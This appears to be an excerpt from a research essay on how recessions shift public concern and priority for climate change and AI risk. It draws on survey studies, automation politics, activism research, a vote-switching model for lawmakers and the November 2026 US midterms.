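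Two other studies also link public concern to party politics. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, as described by The Journalist's Resource, compared how weather, media coverage, scientific reports, the economy and politics affected American concern. The two strongest effects came from statements by Democrats in Congress calling for action, which raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills, which lowered it. Republican opposition grew from 2008, just as public worry began to fall. In *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party loyalty became a steadily better predictor of environmental concern. The parties' supporters divided more clearly over global warming than over most other problems. Guber also found that people divide by party only once they know something about an issue and where their leaders stand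 on it.

Party cues almost certainly mattered in the United States, but they are weaker as a general explanation. A representative may vote against climate bills because voters in the district already support them less, so the voting record may be a result of public opinion. Party cues and the economy can also work together. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found that unemployment lowered concern as well, and a politician can argue more easily against an expensive climate law when people are out of work.

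New Zealand does not fit the party explanation well. Its parties were moving closer together on the environment in 2008, yet voters came to give the issue far less priority. Kenny tested whether having left-wing parties in government had an effect across 16 countries and found none, although the make-up of a government is a crude measure of what leaders tell the public.

The weather may explain another part of the American decline. In a series of surveys reported by Ipsos (2012), belief in warming dropped by about 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2009, mostly among people who distrusted climate scientists. These people were also especially aware that 2008 had been an unusually cool year. People who don't trust the experts have to rely on their own observations, and a cool year looks like evidence against warming. The weather can explain who changed their minds, which unemployment alone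 explains badly, but not why people decided that jobs should come first.

### Jobs against the environment in twenty countries

The best evidence on priority comes from Kenny's comparison of 20 countries, which covers 44,315 people. It uses World Values Survey data from before the recession (2004 to 2007) and after it (2010 to 2014). Respondents chose between protecting the environment, even if this meant slower growth and some lost jobs, and putting growth and jobs first, even if the environment suffered.

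Countries had very different recessions, and public opinion moved in different directions. Averaged across countries, the share choosing the environment fell by only 3 points from 57 percent. But it fell by 28 points in Spain and 16 in the United States, and rose by 13 in Germany and 16 in South Korea. Unemployment and the share choosing the environment did not rise together in any country. Kenny's model predicts a 62 percent chance that an otherwise average person will choose the environment when unemployment is 3.5 percent and a 45 percent chance when it is 12.5 percent, a drop of nearly 2 percentage points for each point of unemployment. Leaving out Spain, the extreme case, did not weaken the relationship.

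National income, economic growth and household income made no significant difference once Kenny accounted for unemployment. Unemployed people were less likely than full-time workers to choose the environment. These results count against the simplest luxury explanation, that people care more when they are richer. An explanation based on security fits better, because rising unemployment can frighten people whose income has not changed. Crowding out also fits, since politicians and the press talk constantly about unemployment figures, and Kenny's design cannot separate these two explanations.

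The question asks people to weigh a cleaner environment against lost jobs, and losing a job is worse in a recession. A Spaniard whose answer changed between 2007 and 2011 may have cared just as much about pollution but become less willing to see anyone lose work over it. The question therefore measures a mix of priority and willingness to make sacrifices, and is a poor measure of how worried people were.

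An experiment in Britain gives some support to a causal link. In *The role of economic perceptions in influencing views on climate change* (2017), Kenny randomly varied the order of survey questions so that some respondents were thinking about the economy when asked about climate change. Their view of the economy then affected whether they wanted urgent action. The random order rules out many of the confounding factors in the other studies. But a brief reminder of the economy is much weaker than a recession, and an earlier experiment in the United States that tried to change people's views of the economy found no effect, possibly because it failed to change those views.

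### The pandemic as a second test

The COVID-19 pandemic was as likely as any event to crowd out concern about climate change, because it brought fear of illness and mass unemployment at once and dominated the news. Resources for the Future, working with Stanford University, interviewed 999 American adults between May and August 2020. National unemployment was 13 percent in May, a level the country had not seen since the Great Depression.

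American opinion barely reacted. In the survey, 81 percent believed the earth had been warming, among the highest figures since the series began in 1997, and a record 82 percent wanted the federal government to do at least a moderate amount about it. The issue public, those to whom the subject is of great personal importance, also reached a record 25 percent. Resources for the Future concludes that the evidence appears to refute the luxury account. But the survey mostly compares new respondents with those interviewed in 2018, and like any comparison between averages, it can't rule out that opinion was already rising and the pandemic slowed the rise.

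Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign of falling concern about climate change, and according to Local News Matters (2021) most of the measures did not move at all. Respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. The British Psychological Society notes that earlier studies had hinted that other worries crowd out concern about climate change, but those studies had small samples. Because Evensen and colleagues surveyed the whole panel twice, their result also bears on effects that reach everyone at once, which comparisons between individuals would miss.

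The pattern was different on Twitter. TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says* describes work by the political scientist Oleg Smirnov, who compared posts about climate change during the pandemic with those from 2019. His abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), reports that climate posts became less negative, with less fear and anger, as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. Smirnov takes this as support for Weber's theory. But Twitter users are an unusual group, and the people who posted about climate change in a bad month of the pandemic may not be the ones who posted in 2019. People can also stop posting angrily about a danger and still tell a pollster that it worries them.

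The two kinds of evidence are compatible if worry and attention are different things. Sisco and colleagues used this distinction in 2023 to test separately for a finite pool of worry and a finite pool of attention. Attention is limited by the hours a person has to read, search and post, but worry may have no such limit. A survey question also reminds respondents of climate change, so they can report a worry they had not thought about for weeks. On this reading, the British panel is evidence against a finite pool of worry, while the posts Smirnov studied and the searches Kahn and Kotchen studied are evidence for a finite pool of attention.

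The pandemic was also an unusual recession. Job losses came suddenly, and both governments replaced much of the lost income, Britain by paying the wages of furloughed workers. Fear of long unemployment, which seems to have driven the results in Kenny's 20 countries, had little time to build up before either survey. Unlike the World Values Survey, neither survey asked people to choose between the climate and jobs. Ranking climate change as a greater threat than a virus is some evidence that people give it priority, but they could still want the government to deal with the virus first.

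### Recovery, concern and priority

American opinion on climate change took years to recover from the Great Recession. In the World Values Survey, the priority given to the environment was still well below its old level in the early 2010s. The share of Americans with strong opinions on global warming rose from 41 percent in 2010 to 55 percent in 2020, when belief was also back near its peak. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Ballew, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2019) collects a decade of surveys on these trends. It is hard to name a single year of recovery because belief, strength of opinion and priority may have recovered at different times. Strong opinions had become less common again by 2024 without another long recession, so downturns are not the only thing that can weaken them.

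Environmental organisations may have kept support from falling further. Robert Rohrschneider, a political scientist who studied survey data from 2010, recalled in a press release quoted by Nature World News (2015) that environmentalists in the 1970s could make progress only after governments had dealt with the economy. By the time of the Great Recession, there were green parties and an established movement to keep people interested. This explanation is plausible, and Swedish research cited by Kenny also suggests that the effect of recessions on environmental concern has weakened over time. But the explanation rests on comparing decades that differ in many other ways.

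The Great Recession probably made some Americans, especially those in the labour force, less convinced of climate change or less worried about it. No study shows that the recession caused most of the fall in concern, and conflict between the parties explains the fall at least as well. Concern then held up through the first months of the far more sudden downturn of 2020, perhaps because the issue was older by then and more people had firm views on it. There is little evidence that a recession would wipe out concern about a long-term danger.

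The evidence that recessions lower the priority people give to climate change is stronger and comes from more countries. When people had to choose between the environment and jobs, or name the single most important issue, fewer chose the environment where unemployment was higher. The mechanism is uncertain, because in New Zealand the fall was no steeper among people whose own finances had suffered. The California result is also in doubt, because it depends on ignoring other changes over time. A government reading such polls in 2010 would have seen much less reason to pass an expensive climate law than in 2007, even though most voters still believed climate change was a problem. AI campaigners could likewise find that people still believe in the risk but give it lower priority during a recession, although AI, unlike climate change, might itself cause unemployment.

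## What a downturn would do to concern about AI

Nobody has seen what a recession does to public concern about AI, because that concern became widespread in 2023 and the last American recession was in spring 2020. Predictions therefore rely on comparisons with climate change, research into earlier kinds of automation, and experiments that describe job losses to people who have not suffered them. The comparison with climate change is weaker than it looks, because the next recession could start in the AI industry or push companies to replace staff with AI.

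### The American economy in early December 2026

The US economy was growing, but hiring had stalled. *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reports that growth reached 3.4 percent in the third quarter. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October and 4 percent in November (Hindustan Times, *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November*, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier counts for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Such a month is less alarming than it once was. Some economists think the country needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because many people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving.

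Part of the growth depends on AI investment. After losing 117,000 jobs in 2025, factories and construction firms added 196,000 in the first ten months of 2026, almost a quarter of all new jobs, according to figures in The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). Not all of these jobs came from AI, but spending on data centre construction had nearly doubled in a year.

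AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. At the low point, the chipmaker Nvidia was down 48 percent from its peak, according to Fakti.bg's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis (2026). Prices then partly recovered. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) put Nvidia about 34 percent below its October record on 1 December, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies was still up about 8 percent for the year.

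Most forecasters did not expect a recession soon. Pringle cites a consensus forecast of 2.2 percent growth in 2027 and a Federal Reserve Bank of New York indicator that put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4 percent. She also quotes Michael Pearce of the consultancy Oxford Economics, who expects the next downturn to be deeper than usual because the government has less money to fight it.

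### Four effects that pull in different directions

A recession could affect opinion about AI in at least four ways. Worry about jobs could crowd out concern about AI risk. People could blame AI for the job losses and become more hostile to it. Limits on AI could look more expensive, because growth depends on the industry. And if the recession began with a collapse in AI investment, the technology could seem less powerful and so less threatening. The table shows which way each effect would push opinion.

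| Effect | Concern about AI | Priority of AI | Support for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Little change | Down | Down |
| Blame for job losses | Up, mainly about jobs | Up | Up |
| Costlier limits | No change | No change | Down |
| Investment bust | Down | Down | Down |

Several of these could happen at once, even to the same person. Only blame pushes opinion towards stricter rules, so the outcome depends heavily on how strong the blame would be.

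### Crowding out in numbers

The climate studies suggest that a recession would lower the priority people give to AI risk more than it would lower their concern about it. Kenny's comparison of 20 countries gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In his model, each extra percentage point of unemployment made an average person about 1.9 percentage points less likely to choose the environment over growth and jobs.

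Suppose American unemployment rose from 4.1 to 7.1 percent, and people weighed AI safety against jobs just as Kenny's respondents weighed the environment against them. The share choosing safety would then change by

−1.9 × (7.1 − 4.1) ≈ −5.7 percentage points.

If 60 percent would choose safety today, about 54 percent would choose it in the recession, a fall of about 6 points. The size of the fall depends on which study is used. Meyer's estimate for American workers, which combined belief in climate change with support for action, implies a fall of 9 to 15 points.

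The doubtful assumption is that the danger is unrelated to the unemployment. Hardly anyone thought global warming had caused the banking crisis of 2008, so the recession gave people no new reason to fear it. But people could easily blame AI for the next recession. If a third of the public blamed it for the job losses, that blame would have to raise the share choosing safety within that third by about 17 points to cancel the 5.7-point fall. That shift is large, but not absurd for people who think they lost their jobs to AI.

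### Would people blame AI?

People are more likely to blame AI if it does take jobs, and it may take more of them in a recession. Pearce argues that companies tend to reorganise their staff in downturns, so the adjustment to AI has "barely begun". International Business Times UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports that Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on economics, warned in a discussion on 12 November 2026 that a recession could be when companies decide not to rehire workers they had laid off because of AI. "That terrifies me," he said. He did not claim that this was the most likely outcome, but if it happened, unemployment would stay high after the economy recovered, and people would have longer to connect it with AI.

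Earlier automation changed how people voted. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied western Europe, where companies had been installing industrial robots for decades. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the occupations that person would probably have had in the pre-automation labour market, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was adopting robots. People who were more exposed gave more support to the radical right. PRI's *Italian Job Part II* (2022) reports an effect of 2.8 percentage points in elections from 1999 to 2015.

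An earlier version of the work, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption at home. This makes it less likely that some local problem caused both the robot adoption and the votes. People exposed to robot adoption were also less satisfied with their government and felt less able to influence politics.

The radical right offered these voters a return to a more secure way of life, often by opposing immigration and globalisation, and did not campaign against robots. AI could likewise push voters towards parties that do not campaign against it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used a language model to sort speeches about AI and work from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and human coders checked a sample. Radical-right speakers sounded much like mainstream conservatives.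 At least 80 percent of their speeches that took a clear view presented AI as an opportunity, and about a third mentioned a threat. On the radical left, about nine in ten described a threat.

A laid-off worker in most of these countries would therefore hear few politicians outside the left blame AI. Less than 1 percent of the speeches linked AI to work. But the speeches were given while most people still had jobs, and parties could change their message quickly if unemployment rose.

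Warnings about job losses have had little effect in experiments. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) describes a later experiment by Zhang and Anil Menon with 2,440 American participants. The researchers told some that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060. The nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not noticeably change their support for government help.

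Using AI does not seem to frighten people either. In an experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), working-age British adults who tried generative AI felt no more at risk than before. They came to like the technology more and became more supportive of progressive social policy. But the experiment took place in mid-2023, and the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that personal job risk may matter more as companies adopt AI widely.

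None of these experiments reproduces the experience of losing a job or watching colleagues lose theirs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on AI politics, suggests that a real backlash would take a two-point rise in unemployment and a clear public story that AI is to blame, though its author offers the number as a guess. On that guess, unemployment of 7.1 percent would be high enough, but it would not produce a real backlash if most people blamed the banks, the president or a war.

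Pessimism about AI and jobs is already common, and blame for a downturn could build on it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that most were pessimistic about AI's effect on the labour market, although they knew little about the subject. AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue in those countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews studies in Spain and Australia which found that people who saw AI as a threat to employment had more negative attitudes to it in general. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who already dislike AI expect the worst from it.

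### Anger that does not become pressure

Even if people did blame AI, they might not press governments to limit it. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who expected AI to replace jobs rather than create them were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. In an experiment with 400 Americans, some participants read about AI as replacing jobs and others as creating them. The first group lost more trust in democratic institutions and was less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

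The experiment is small, and reading a text is much weaker than living through a recession. But the result fits the finding that workers exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics. This is a serious problem for AI risk advocates, because they rely on concerned people taking action to change policy.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, found a similar mood in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system "rigged". The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay. The data cannot show whether fear of AI causes the pessimism or the other way round. People who think the system is rigged may join a protest, vote for an outsider or give up on politics, and the survey does not show which they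 would choose. Jacobs works partly for Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

### When limits look expensive

A voter could fear AI as much as ever and still oppose a limit on it that seemed to threaten the recovery. Of the four effects, this one seems most likely to weaken support for regulation, although the evidence for it comes mostly from climate surveys in which people chose between the environment and jobs. No pollster has yet asked Americans to choose between AI safety and jobs during a recession, and Quinnipiac's question about slowing AI did not mention unemployment.

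Limits may cost the economy less than it appears. Furman estimated that the AI boom was adding 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points to American growth. If AI investment stopped growing in 2027 and that took 0.7 points off the forecast growth of 2.2 percent, the economy would still grow by 1.5 percent. Furman also thought that about 75 percent of data centre investment was spent on imports, which led the economist Paul Krugman to suggest that a cut would hurt mainly Taiwan and Korea.

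A real collapse in investment would do more economic damage. The economists agreed that the main damage to the United States would come through falling share prices, because people who lose savings spend less. Furman pointed out, though, that stock market crashes alone had rarely caused recessions.

Voters and politicians may react to the visible costs rather than to such estimates. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent as AI shares sold off after voters in the November midterm elections backed limits on data centres. The Business Times also attributes the month's losses to a leadership crisis at Nvidia and to circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers, so nobody can say how much of the fall the elections caused. An industry lobbyist could still blame the fall on regulation. The voters backed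 the limits before the fall, while unemployment was low, so the vote does not show whether they would accept such losses in a recession.

Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, even after allowing for ideology, country and year. A recession would probably strengthen this tendency, because voters hold governments responsible for the economy. The study does not follow what happens when a party takes power, but the difference is what one would expect if ministers worried about growth.

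### If the boom collapses

An AI crash could persuade people that the companies had exaggerated what their systems could do. Some people fear losing control of AI because they expect companies to build machines more capable than humans, and they would then worry less. Some of that relief would be reasonable, since companies with less money would probably develop new systems more slowly.

Share prices are a poor guide to the danger, however, because they reflect expected profits rather than what a system can do. In the same discussion as Furman, the economist Jared Bernstein said he thought an AI bubble was likely because the industry earned just under $300 billion and would need to earn $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its planned spending. A system could be extremely capable and still fail to earn that much. Existing models would also keep working if their makers went bankrupt.

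The autumn of 2026 was a small natural experiment in how a downturn affects concern about AI, but the polls on losing control of AI described earlier were taken before the steepest falls in November. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, moving the predicted arrival of transformative AI from 2060 to 2026 made people only slightly more anxious about their jobs. This is some evidence that a few weeks of falling Nvidia shares probably would not change their fears much. A collapse that lasted for years might, especially if AI products also stopped improving.

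### When job worries and extinction worries part ways

Advocates of a pause often treat people worried about their jobs as natural allies, and in a growing economy they can be. A recession could divide the two groups, because a pause might itself put people out of work. An electrician who wires data centres, for example, could lose his job if companies stopped building them. Nor would a pause help someone who had lost her job at a call centre that now uses AI, because her employer could keep using the system it already has.

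The neighbour might prefer a tax on employers who replace workers, or a legal right to have a person make certain decisions. Those rules could protect her without stopping a company from training a system that nobody can control. A pause could prevent that training and still leave her unprotected. The two groups want different things from the government, although both would tell a pollster that they are very worried about AI.

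Some policies appeal both to people worried about jobs and to people who fear extinction. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. He later introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the building of new AI data centres, which would also limit the computing power available for training AI. But a halt would take work directly from construction workers like Dana's brother, so it could become much harder to defend once building work was scarce.

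Governments could also try to satisfy people who fear for their jobs by compensating those who lose work, without slowing AI. Few politicians were discussing this by 2026. Compensation made up 2.3 percent of the responses proposed in the parliamentary speeches, against 55.2 percent for investing in AI and helping people adopt it. Payments might win over many workers, since most of those Jacobs surveyed would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. But a fifth would refuse even 120 percent of their salary, so payments would not end all the opposition. If payments ended most of it, advocates who had recruited mainly through fear of unemployment could lose those supporters while the danger of losing control of AI remained.

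### Data that could settle it

The best test would be a panel survey that runs into a recession and out of it, in regions that lose different numbers of jobs for different reasons. For each person, researchers would estimate

change in opinion = *a* + *β* × *U* + *γ* × *A* + error,

where *U* is the rise in local unemployment and *A* is the part of that rise that comes from AI. If crowding out dominates, *β* should be negative, since any lost job would push AI down people's lists. If people blame AI, *γ* should be positive, because losses from AI would raise concern in a way that losses from a closed car factory would not.

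Measuring *A* would be difficult because employers may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales. Researchers could instead adapt the method that Anelli and colleagues used for robots, and predict each region's job losses based on which jobs people there had before the recession and how easily AI could do them.

The panel would need separate questions on concern about losing control of AI, concern about jobs, how high a priority AI is, and support for a pause that would eliminate a stated number of jobs. If people had come to see limits on AI as too expensive, support for a pause should fall most in places that build data centres, while concern about losing control stayed the same. If the crash had made AI seem less capable, people should also rate its abilities lower, even in places that had lost no jobs.

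Like Kenny's New Zealand panel, a comparison of regions would miss anything that changed opinion everywhere at once. Running the same survey in several countries would help, because their recessions would differ in timing and depth. The panel would also need thousands of people, since the effect in the worked example is only about 6 points. The first interviews must happen before unemployment rises, because people who have already lost their jobs cannot reliably recall how worried about AI they used to be.

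## How low-cost and committed supporters differ in effect

A recession would do little harm to AI risk advocacy if the supporters it drove away had never affected policy. Most people who want rules for AI are low-cost supporters. Lawmakers have more reason to respond to the committed few, because only voters who would switch candidates over the issue can change a result. Low-cost supporters matter more in a referendum, where votes count equally however strongly people feel. The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer evidence on both kinds of supporter, although most of it concerns data centres rather than the dangers of advanced AI.

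### Who keeps acting

The 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi is the classic case for studying who follows through. Volunteers had to apply, and some of those who were accepted withdrew before the summer began. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew, about a quarter of the total. Both groups supported the cause and had offered to take a serious risk for it, so lack of sympathy cannot easily explain why some withdrew.

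The people who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. A student whose roommate is also going has company and someone to answer to if she backs out. The Dutch petition against cruise missiles lost signers for a similar reason. But the ties may be partly a result of commitment, because a more dedicated student joins more groups and so meets more people who are going. The application forms cannot show which came first.

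McAdam also found that both groups had been politically active before 1964, but afterwards the volunteers were far more active than the people who had withdrawn, and they remained so for years. Volunteers who kept in contact with each other were the most active. Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, a blog essay on this research, reports that taking part had by far the largest coefficient (5.008) in McAdam's analysis of later activism. The number of fellow volunteers a person was still in contact with in 1970 also mattered, but its coefficient was much smaller.

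Those coefficients are hard to compare because taking part is a yes-or-no measure, while the other variable counts individual contacts. If each contact had a coefficient of 0.5, ten contacts would matter as much as taking part. McAdam also did not assign people to Mississippi at random. Those who withdrew already had weaker ties, and they might have left politics even if they had gone. Still, the study gives organisers of AI protests a reason to recruit groups of friends or existing clubs, whose members will notice if someone misses a march, rather than individuals who join a mailing list alone.

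### Whether a small step leads to a larger one

Many campaigns start by asking people to do something small, such as sign a petition or wear a ribbon, in the hope that they will later do more. Critics call such gestures slacktivism and suspect that people make them instead of doing more. Both outcomes are plausible, since someone who signs a petition may come to think of herself as a supporter and act accordingly, or she may feel that she has done her share.

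Kristofferson, White and Peloza tested this in a series of experiments. Ben Messaoud's *Slacktivist behavior* describes the first, in which researchers stopped people just before Remembrance Day and randomly assigned them to receive a poppy to wear publicly, a poppy in private, or, as a control, no poppy. Everyone then had a chance to donate to veterans. People given a poppy in private donated more than those who wore one publicly, who gave about as little as the control group.

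According to the researchers, a visible poppy already makes a good impression on others, which removes one reason to donate. A person who accepts a poppy in private has impressed nobody, and is more likely to think about whether she cares about veterans. *Slackers unite* (2013), the University of Chicago's summary of the research, therefore advises charities to make token support more private or to remind people of the values they share with the cause. People who wore the poppy publicly gave no less than the control group, but they didn't give more either.

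Other evidence is more favourable to small steps. After the mass shooting in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012, researchers invited people online to sign a petition for a ban on assault rifles or for gun rights, depending on their views, and then asked them to donate. Signers were more likely than others to give to a charity on their side of the issue. But people chose whether to sign, so the signers may have cared more from the start. The same doubt applies to the surveys by Štětka and Mazák that Ben Messaoud cites, in which people who were politically involved online also did more later. The poppy experiment avoids this problem because its participants were assigned to groups at random.

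These studies are weak evidence about years of activism, since a small donation a few minutes later is still a low-cost act. They do suggest that an AI group should not assume that 50,000 people who sign a public pledge are all on their way to becoming activists.

### Which AI harms move people

Advocates also disagree about which danger to emphasize. In the Seismic Foundation's message test, jobs ranked first and extinction last. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the aim as finding the messages that would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. But participants only compared messages, so the test didn't measure action. It measured even intention only loosely, because a person can find one message more compelling than three others without planning to act on it.

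In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which won the test, might therefore lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representative. Messages about children may be more useful politically. They scored well whatever their exact wording, and people in both parties regard children's safety as a proper concern of government.

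A ranking based on averages can also hide the people a protest group most needs. Suppose 100 people all find one message mildly persuasive, while another bores 97 of them but persuades the other three to join a group. The second message would produce more activists, even though the first would win Seismic's test. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved today's AI safety advocates to act, though they regard those advocates as unusual. Extinction messages did somewhat better among 18- to 24-year-olds, coming fourth of the six themes. A campaign that needs millions of voters should take the ranking seriously, but one that needs 200 people willing to risk arrest could reasonably ignore it.

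Trippenbach and colleagues also used Seismic's five-country survey to identify two groups of people most inclined to act. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are fairly affluent, slightly older and progressive, and they vote and sign petitions at high rates. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million, use AI heavily, fear for their own jobs and join protests much more often than average. The survey measured their willingness to take civic action in general but did not track whether they acted over AI. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that later research use donation and membership records.

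### What a lawmaker stands to gain

Suppose a candidate is deciding whether to back a strict rule for AI companies. Let *N* be the number of voters, *s* the share who favour the rule and *o* the share who oppose it. Let *a* be the fraction of supporters who would switch their vote to the candidate because of the rule, and *b* the fraction of opponents who would switch away. Then

net votes gained = *N* × (*s* × *a* − *o* × *b*).

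In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 65 percent favour the rule and 25 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of supporters would switch their votes to the candidate for backing the rule, the candidate gains 65,000 × 0.02 = 1,300 votes. If 10 percent of opponents would switch away, the candidate loses 25,000 × 0.10 = 2,500. The candidate therefore loses a net 1,200 votes by backing the rule, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than two to one. Dana is among the 65,000 supporters, but she votes as she always has, so she isn't counted in the 1,300.

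The table shows how the result changes when a campaign alters one number at a time.

| Situation | Votes gained | Votes lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,300 | 2,500 | −1,200 |
| Support rises from 65% to 75% | 1,500 | 2,500 | −1,000 |
| Supporters who would switch rise from 2% to 4% | 2,600 | 2,500 | +100 |
| Opposition falls from 25% to 13% | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 |

Winning over another 10,000 people who feel as mildly as Dana would gain the candidate only 200 votes. Even if every voter in the district favoured the rule that mildly, the candidate would gain 2,000. But persuading 1,300 existing supporters to change their vote over the rule would be enough to make the rule worth backing for the candidate. The break-even point is *a* = (*o* × *b*) / *s*, which is about 3.8 percent here. A campaign can also win by calming opponents, since each one who stops caring saves the candidate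 five times as many votes as a new mild supporter adds. However, the opponents who would switch their vote are probably the hardest to calm.

The formula leaves out several factors. A passionate supporter who already votes for the candidate adds nothing to *a*, so a movement whose members all belong to one party has little to offer that party's candidates in a general election, except perhaps higher turnout. Voters also have to know where the candidate stands. Committed supporters also canvass, donate and attend meetings, which can matter more than their votes. An industry with few voters on its side can spend money instead.

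### Governors and senators before an election

If single-issue voters matter in this way, politicians should pay more attention to them when re-election is at stake. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, tested this with environmental policy in American states from 1960 to 2000. Many states have term limits for governors. Governors in their final term cannot run for re-election, so any difference between their policies and those of governors who can run again suggests how elections affect policy.

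List and Sturm found that being able to run again strongly affected how much governors spent on the environment. Governors who could run again spent more than those who could not in states with many committed environmentalists, and less in states with few. Hardly anyone chooses a governor mainly over environmental spending, and List and Sturm argue that this is why governors can use it to attract a small group of voters while losing few others. Final-term governors may differ in other ways, such as having more experience, but experience alone would not raise spending in some states and lower it in others.

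*The Tyranny of the Single-Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2021) applied the same reasoning to the US Senate. Senators serve staggered six-year terms, so at any time some are closer to an election than others. As their elections approached, Democratic senators became more likely to vote against gun control, and Republican senators became more likely to vote for environmental protection. Retiring senators did not change how they voted. Both groups moved away from their party's usual position and towards that of a minority that cared intensely about the issue.

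The effect also depended on the size of the minority, and appeared only in states where the minority was neither very small nor very large. A senator can ignore a very small group, and presumably has sided with a very large one all along, so has no need to change course. On abortion, elections made no difference, which Bouton and colleagues attribute to committed minorities on both sides. In the formula, *s* × *a* and *o* × *b* roughly cancel out, so the senator is free to vote according to conviction or party.

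It is unclear which of these issues AI will come to resemble. Opponents of AI rules have no clear equivalent of the gun owners who vote against any restriction. Few ordinary voters would abandon a candidate for requiring safety tests, so *b* may be far below the 10 percent in the example. The committed opponents are mostly companies and investors, who use money to gain influence. That could change if thousands of construction workers came to depend on data centres for work.

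### Where broad opinion counts

A referendum avoids the candidate's problem. If everyone with an opinion in the example district voted, the rule would pass by 65,000 votes to 25,000, even though a candidate who backed it would have lost 1,200 votes. Dana only has to tick one more box on a ballot paper she was already filling in, rather than give up her party or travel for three hours. Committed people are still needed to draft the measure and get it onto the ballot, but after that a mild supporter is as useful as a passionate one.

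Broad opinion also limits what a committed minority can win from legislators. A minority that blocks a popular rule relies on most of the rule's supporters not basing their vote on it. In the example, the minority loses its advantage once 4 percent of those supporters do base their vote on it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that found that elites and institutions mainly determine policy when the public gives an issue low priority. A scandal or an accident can raise that priority quickly, and a legislator who has sided with the minority then risks losing votes.

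The same limit applies to AI risk advocates, who are also a committed minority. In the Quinnipiac poll, independent safety standards had far more support than a halt to building powerful systems. A small group that presses for mandatory testing is asking legislators to do something popular. If it presses for a pause, it would need many more people who would switch their vote, to make up for much narrower support.

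### AI as a factor in the November 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first national US elections in which AI was a prominent issue. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total of 56 percent but describes the subject as AI and data centres together. That figure doesn't show how many voters were thinking of anything beyond data centres.

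By contrast, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two results are compatible because the questions differed. A voter can call five issues major factors, but Buchanan's figure seems to count only those who put AI first. In the same polling, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Many voters evidently wanted AI rules even though AI did not drive their votes.

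Neither question measured *a*, the fraction of supporters who would switch. A lifelong Democrat can call data centres crucial and vote for the candidate she would have chosen anyway. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. As a rough guide to scale, if Buchanan's 1 percent of the 100,000 voters in the example had switched to the candidate over AI, the candidate would have gained 1,000 votes, fewer than the 1,300 in the first row of the table. That many voters could decide a close race but would be far too few to explain a national landslide.

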